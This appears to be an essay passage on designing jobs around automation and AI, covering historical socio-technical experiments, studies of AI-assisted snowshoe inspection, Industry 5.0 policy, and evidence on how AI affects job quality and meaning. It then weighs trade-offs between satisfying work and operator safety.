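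Complexity apparently did not harm these operators, which is a reason not to protect people by making their jobs as simple as possible. But these are correlations, and healthier or more capable operators may have ended up in the better control rooms. A bad job can also make a plant less safe and more expensive to run. Bainbridge notes that stress leads to errors, and that poor health and low satisfaction cost employers money through absence.

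### Building technology around skill

People were trying to design better jobs around machines long before AI. In 1951, Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, reported on British coal mines that had installed machinery for cutting long coal faces. Small teams had previously done the whole job of getting coal, but managers then split it into narrow tasks across three shifts, and the miners became isolated and often stayed away. In some pits, miners with similar equipment shared all the tasks and organised themselves. Trist and his colleagues later found that these miners produced more coal and were absent less often.

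The researchers had compared only a few coal faces, and the National Coal Board did little to spread the idea. But the mines showed that the same machinery could support two very different kinds of job. This finding became the basis of socio-technical design.

In the mid-1970s, workers facing job cuts at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, wanted a say in what the company made as well as how it was made. Their union representatives asked the workforce what else they could produce with their skills and machines, and in 1976 published a plan with about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney dialysis machines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways. They also proposed remote-controlled devices that would copy a skilled worker's movements in places too dangerous for people. These devices would still depend on the worker's judgement, which an independent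 robot would have to replace.

Management rejected the plan. Supporters built a few prototypes, including the road-rail vehicle. These suggested that some of the ideas were practical, but not that they would sell. The workers had no power over the company's products, and neither the government nor the national unions gave them enough support to change that. Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the plan's leaders, lost his job at Lucas in 1981 and later became one of the best-known advocates of human-centred technology.

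Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, came to similar conclusions. He described a largely automatic light-bulb factory in which a woman repeated, every few seconds, one simple movement that the engineers had not automated. He argued that if they had thought of her as a robot with all the abilities of a person, they would have been appalled at the waste and would have redesigned the line to use those abilities, which would have given her more human work.

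In the 1980s Rosenbrock's group developed software for a computer-controlled lathe that let a skilled machinist plan the cutting and program the machine on the shop floor. A European project with British, Danish and German partners then extended the approach to product design and production planning. These prototypes showed that the technology was feasible, but not that it would make a factory more profitable, and companies had little reason to replace systems they had already bought. Programming at the machine did become common, especially in German workshops, but companies could buy it as a convenient feature without giving machinists any more influence over the rest of their work.

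The West German government began paying for experiments to improve working conditions in 1974, under a programme to "humanise" working life. Some German companies also reorganised work for commercial reasons. Martin and colleagues describe a Felten & Guilleaume factory in Nordenham that had 567 employees in 1985 and made electrical switchgear and motors. Sales had stagnated, and managers saw little prospect of cutting labour costs through more automation.

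At one company, part of the mechanical workshop became a "production island". Its workers set up the machines, made the products, ordered raw materials, did routine maintenance, inspected quality and planned their own work up to a week ahead. After a year and a half, products took half as long to pass through the workshop, output per person had risen by 25 per cent, and the workers were proud of their work. The company extended the idea to the rest of the workshop, to assembly and then to office work.

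The result is impressive, but it comes from one company, with no comparison group, and was reported by writers who favoured the approach. The company also changed several things at once, so the gain may have come as much from shorter chains of command as from better jobs. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that kindness is the only reason for a company to offer varied work.

In Scandinavia, unions had more influence over technology. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how computers would affect its members. Norwegian unions also won agreements giving them a right to information about new systems. In the 1980s the UTOPIA project brought Nordic print workers and researchers together to design computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The printers tried out their work with paper and wood mock-ups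 before anyone wrote the software. The product had little commercial success, but designers in many countries adopted the project's use of mock-ups.

Volvo gave workers a whole task at its Uddevalla plant, which opened in the late 1980s. Small teams there built complete cars instead of repeating one operation on a moving line. Volvo closed the plant in 1993, when sales were falling and it had too much capacity. Researchers disagreed over whether the plant had been efficient. Paul Adler and Robert Cole thought that a Californian factory run on Toyota's methods, with short, standardised tasks, was more productive and better at learning from its workers' suggestions. Defenders of Uddevalla replied that it had been improving fast and that Volvo had closed it for reasons other than efficiency.

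Mock-ups, teamwork and programming at the machine spread because a company could adopt each without giving up much control. Workers' influence over which products to make or which technology to buy spread much less. Where it lasted, as in Norway, a union agreement or a law usually supported it.

### Snowshoes and artificial intelligence

Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI for industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)*, propose a method for designing jobs that involve AI. Designers first study the work and the people who do it, then identify which tasks the AI will add, remove or change. They work out what the new tasks will demand of people, including whether the tasks support autonomy, a feeling of competence and good relationships. They measure these demands and their effects, design the system, and measure again once people are using it. The second measurement matters because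 designers can easily be wrong about what people will find satisfying.

Passalacqua and colleagues tried the method on a factory job in which the last worker on an assembly line checks snowshoes for defects. One version of an AI system was always right and decided which snowshoes to send to customers. The other was right 83 per cent of the time and left the decision to the worker. In a pilot study with nine engineering students, both versions improved performance, but students who used the second reported more autonomy, motivation and engagement. The researchers recommended the second version for the factory, but three students per group is very little evidence for such a firm recommendation.

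They and others then ran a larger experiment, described in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024). They assigned 102 students at random to train with no AI, partial AI that suggested a decision, or full AI that made it. The partial AI missed one defect in six, as in the pilot, and the full AI missed none. Each student checked 30 snowshoes, six of them defective, and finished assembling the good ones. The students then checked another 30.

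Students who trained with full AI later found defects less accurately on their own than those who trained with partial AI. The partial group did about as well as students who had never had AI. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 33 people took this unaided test, or about eleven per group, apparently because the others went on to different conditions.

Almost all the students provided data on motivation, but the results were less clear. Students with partial AI felt more autonomy and saw more value in the training than those with full AI. Unlike in the pilot, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the task for its own sake. They also did not differ significantly in how competent or engaged they said they felt. A sensor vest recorded steadier movement with partial AI, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of engagement, but it could equally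 have reflected a different rhythm of work.

The groups also differed in whether they had a good reason to inspect the snowshoes, not just in who made the decision. The students with partial AI had a reason because they knew that it missed some defects, while those with full AI had none. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give both groups equally accurate AI and vary only who decides. To find out whether the sense of purpose lasts, they would also have to study factory workers for months instead of students for an afternoon.

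### Industry 5.0

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies the older principles of work design to AI. A person's task should include preparing, planning, doing and checking the work, and should visibly matter to somebody else. It should use a range of skills, leave room for decisions, provide feedback, involve contact with colleagues and help the person learn. He warns against leaving people only marginal tasks, as the leftover rule tends to do. He also notes that AI can create new work for people, for example when maintenance specialists have to discuss what a prediction means.

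The European Commission adopted similar ideas as policy in 2021, when it announced Industry 5.0. It wanted industry to be human-centred, sustainable and resilient, and presented this as an addition to Industry 4.0, a German initiative from 2011 to modernise manufacturing with digital technology. In Hirsch-Kreinsen's account, Industry 4.0 starts from the technology and treats work as partly dependent on it, while Industry 5.0 starts from human-centred work and fits the technology to it. This is almost the same as the difference between techno-centred and human-centred automation.

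Hirsch-Kreinsen thinks the contrast is unfair to Industry 4.0, because the metalworkers' union took part from early on and the debate covered job design from the outset. Passalacqua and colleagues report a literature review that found 4,885 studies on Industry 4.0 and human factors, only 36 of which were really about people. Both accounts could be true if policymakers discussed work while most engineers wrote about machines. Hirsch-Kreinsen may also be kinder to the German debate because he was involved in it for years.

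He is rather pessimistic about Industry 5.0 itself. Its goals are broad and unspecific, few companies have taken part in the discussion, and many Germans involved in Industry 4.0 see it as unnecessary competition. Economic crisis and enthusiasm for AI have made the quality of work a lower political priority. Many German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, now expect digital technology to eliminate jobs and resist it. He expects both programmes to lose political importance. His essay is a judgement rather than a survey, but Industry 5.0 does rely on companies' goodwill, which makes it vulnerable when money is short.

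### AI and the quality of jobs

So far, there is no strong evidence that AI makes jobs better or worse. *AI and Worker Well-being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used nationally representative Finnish data from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. People who were personally involved with AI were more engaged in their work, especially if AI was essential to it, but this may be because engaged employees are the first to take up a new tool. Most of the data was also collected before people could hand whole tasks to AI agents.

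It probably matters more whether workers direct the software or are managed by it. The European Commission (2025) reports that computers automatically set the schedules of 24 per cent of EU workers, and warns that such systems can increase stress and reduce autonomy, particularly in transport and mining. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, notes that research links management by algorithm to more intense work and less autonomy. The effects seem to be milder where workers keep some autonomy, have their organisation's support and can use their skills. Such software can take away even the control over working times that the refinery operator still has.

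Automating the easy tasks in a job may leave work that suits experts but wears out everyone else. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite a study by Waardenburg of a customer service department that automated its simpler enquiries. Employees found more meaning in giving emotional support, but they missed the easy tasks that had given them a rest, and the remaining work felt heavier. In a field experiment at a telemarketing company, Nan Jia and colleagues had AI find promising customers and left the persuasion to people. Skilled sales staff answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more, while less skilled staff benefited much less.

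AI may also take over work that people enjoy. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their own occupations, then used a language model to extend the ratings to more than 10,000 tasks. Computer-based tasks that AI could probably do or speed up scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom than tasks that it probably couldn't, which scored higher for personal contact and building relationships.

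When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, all except the one for creativity. They also counted a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as large enough to matter, so some of these differences could be small. People may still do a task that AI can speed up, but they may enjoy it less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes users who felt less creative and felt less ownership of their work when they revised text that AI had drafted.

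*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) concludes from a review of research that AI can increase or reduce workers' autonomy, depending on how an organisation uses it. Nearly all the evidence it found came from manufacturing or laboratories, which leaves out most of the office workers who now supervise AI. Almost none of the studies followed people over time.

### Do people want more meaningful work?

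In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from what appears to be the same survey of 202 workers. The more pointless a task felt, the more people wanted AI to do all of it. Each standard deviation increase in pointlessness went with a 0.39-point increase, on a five-point scale, in the wish to hand the task over. People also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

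Employers have good reason to ask workers which tasks they want to keep, since people in the same job may disagree and one person may find some tasks much more meaningful than others. One nurse saw great purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests but less in recording patients' vital signs. As Ghia and colleagues accept, a task that feels pointless may still be important. A nurse who takes a patient's pulse every few hours may notice a change that would be easy to miss in a column of figures. The survey also could not measure how people would feel after their dull tasks had gone and a supervisor had filled the time with something else.

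Some people do not want a more demanding job. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that low-skilled workers have several times turned down experiments with group work because they found familiar routines less stressful. Designers who impose variety on these workers override the preferences of the people they claim to put first. It would be fairer to offer the enriched job with matching training and pay, and let people choose. This is easier in a warehouse than in a control room, where whoever is on duty may have to take over from the automation.

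People can also find meaning in their families, friends or hobbies, and an employer should not demand that they find it at work. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish decent work, with fair pay, security and reasonable hours, from meaningful work, which they treat as an ideal. Decent conditions and plenty of free time may well be enough in a job that carries little responsibility, but they are not enough for a control-room operator, because a rich private life does not maintain the skill or understanding needed in an emergency. If the associations that Ekkers found are causal, poor control and confusing information may also damage operators' health, which affects their lives outside work too.

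Companies usually pay to redesign work before they see any benefit. Martin and colleagues argue that a company can recover the cost of more skilled staff by keeping its machines running more of the time. This is plausible in a factory with expensive machines that often stand idle, but less so in a warehouse where packing by hand is cheap. Eurofound's *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition* suggests cheaper improvements, such as letting people adjust their start times or swap shifts. These would make many jobs more pleasant but would not give a refinery operator more control over the process, which would require changes to the software, the training and probably the number of staff.

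Participation can be a formality. A manager may ask operators for their views only after the company has signed the contract, when they can influence little more than details such as the colour of the screen. A decision that changed because of what workers said is one sign that participation was real. Because project deadlines are tight, Martin and colleagues recommend studying a similar working plant, and collecting future users' wishes, well before a design project begins. Legal rights can also help. Works councils in German-speaking countries have fairly extensive rights to take part in decisions about job design, which makes it harder for managers there to treat consultation as optional. However, even strong rights do not help much if workers' representatives are occupied with keeping the factory open.

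### When safety and meaning conflict

Many of the changes that make a job more satisfying also make it safer for operators to take over from the automation. At the refinery, operators who choose between the computer's proposals and see the results get autonomy and feedback, and they also learn how the plant behaves. An hour of manual control gives them something to do and keeps them in practice. According to Martin and colleagues, many small plants have open equipment that operators need to watch directly. They say these operators work better as equals who share the control room and the machinery than under a "boss" at the screen. Moving between the control room and the machinery provides variety, and an operator who has stood next to a pump can better picture what is wrong with it.

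Software can also prompt people to use their judgement without replacing it. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which students who could get AI help on demand learned and practised less. The researchers suggest alerts that point out an important decision but leave the person to make it. The refinery computer could, for instance, warn that two sensors give conflicting readings and let the operator work out which is right, if there was time.

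But more interesting work can make people worse at watching a machine. In the experiments on complacency, people overlooked faults mainly when they had other tasks to do. An operator who is given next week's maintenance plan to write will have a more pleasant shift, but may not notice temperature 703 creeping up. Reliable alarms reduce this risk. Managers can also choose extra work that keeps the operator's attention on the plant, such as finding out why the heat consumption has changed.

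Dull work can also be useful, because routine tasks train beginners and keep experts in practice. If a company lets staff automate every tedious task, they may be happier but less able to take over when the automation fails. The company could have staff take turns doing a small share of the routine work and explain why. People may find a tedious task more worthwhile if they know that someone might depend on their skill in an emergency.

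Operators also have to give up some autonomy when they have only seconds to act. A crew that has lost its airspeed readings needs to follow the procedure rather than its own preferred method. Pilots can have more freedom earlier, when they help to write and test the procedure, and later, when the aircraft is stable and they have to work out what failed.

The hardest conflict arises when the machine is better than the worker. If the AI that checks snowshoes never makes a mistake, a worker with the final say can only add errors. Herrmann suggests that organisations can use less reliable AI under strict human oversight, which keeps people's knowledge necessary. That may be reasonable if the less reliable system is also cheaper or more flexible. It would be hard to justify choosing it just to keep the inspector interested, especially if safety depended on the product, as it does with a brake.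 The company could instead install the accurate system and have the inspector trace where defects come from and help colleagues prevent them. This would give the inspector a complete task that matters to other people.

The safety argument for improving an operator's job is much weaker where the machine can always stop safely and wait. For example, boredom in the person who restarts a packing robot doesn't put anyone's life at risk. That job will improve only if workers bargain for it or the employer decides that their boredom matters in its own right.
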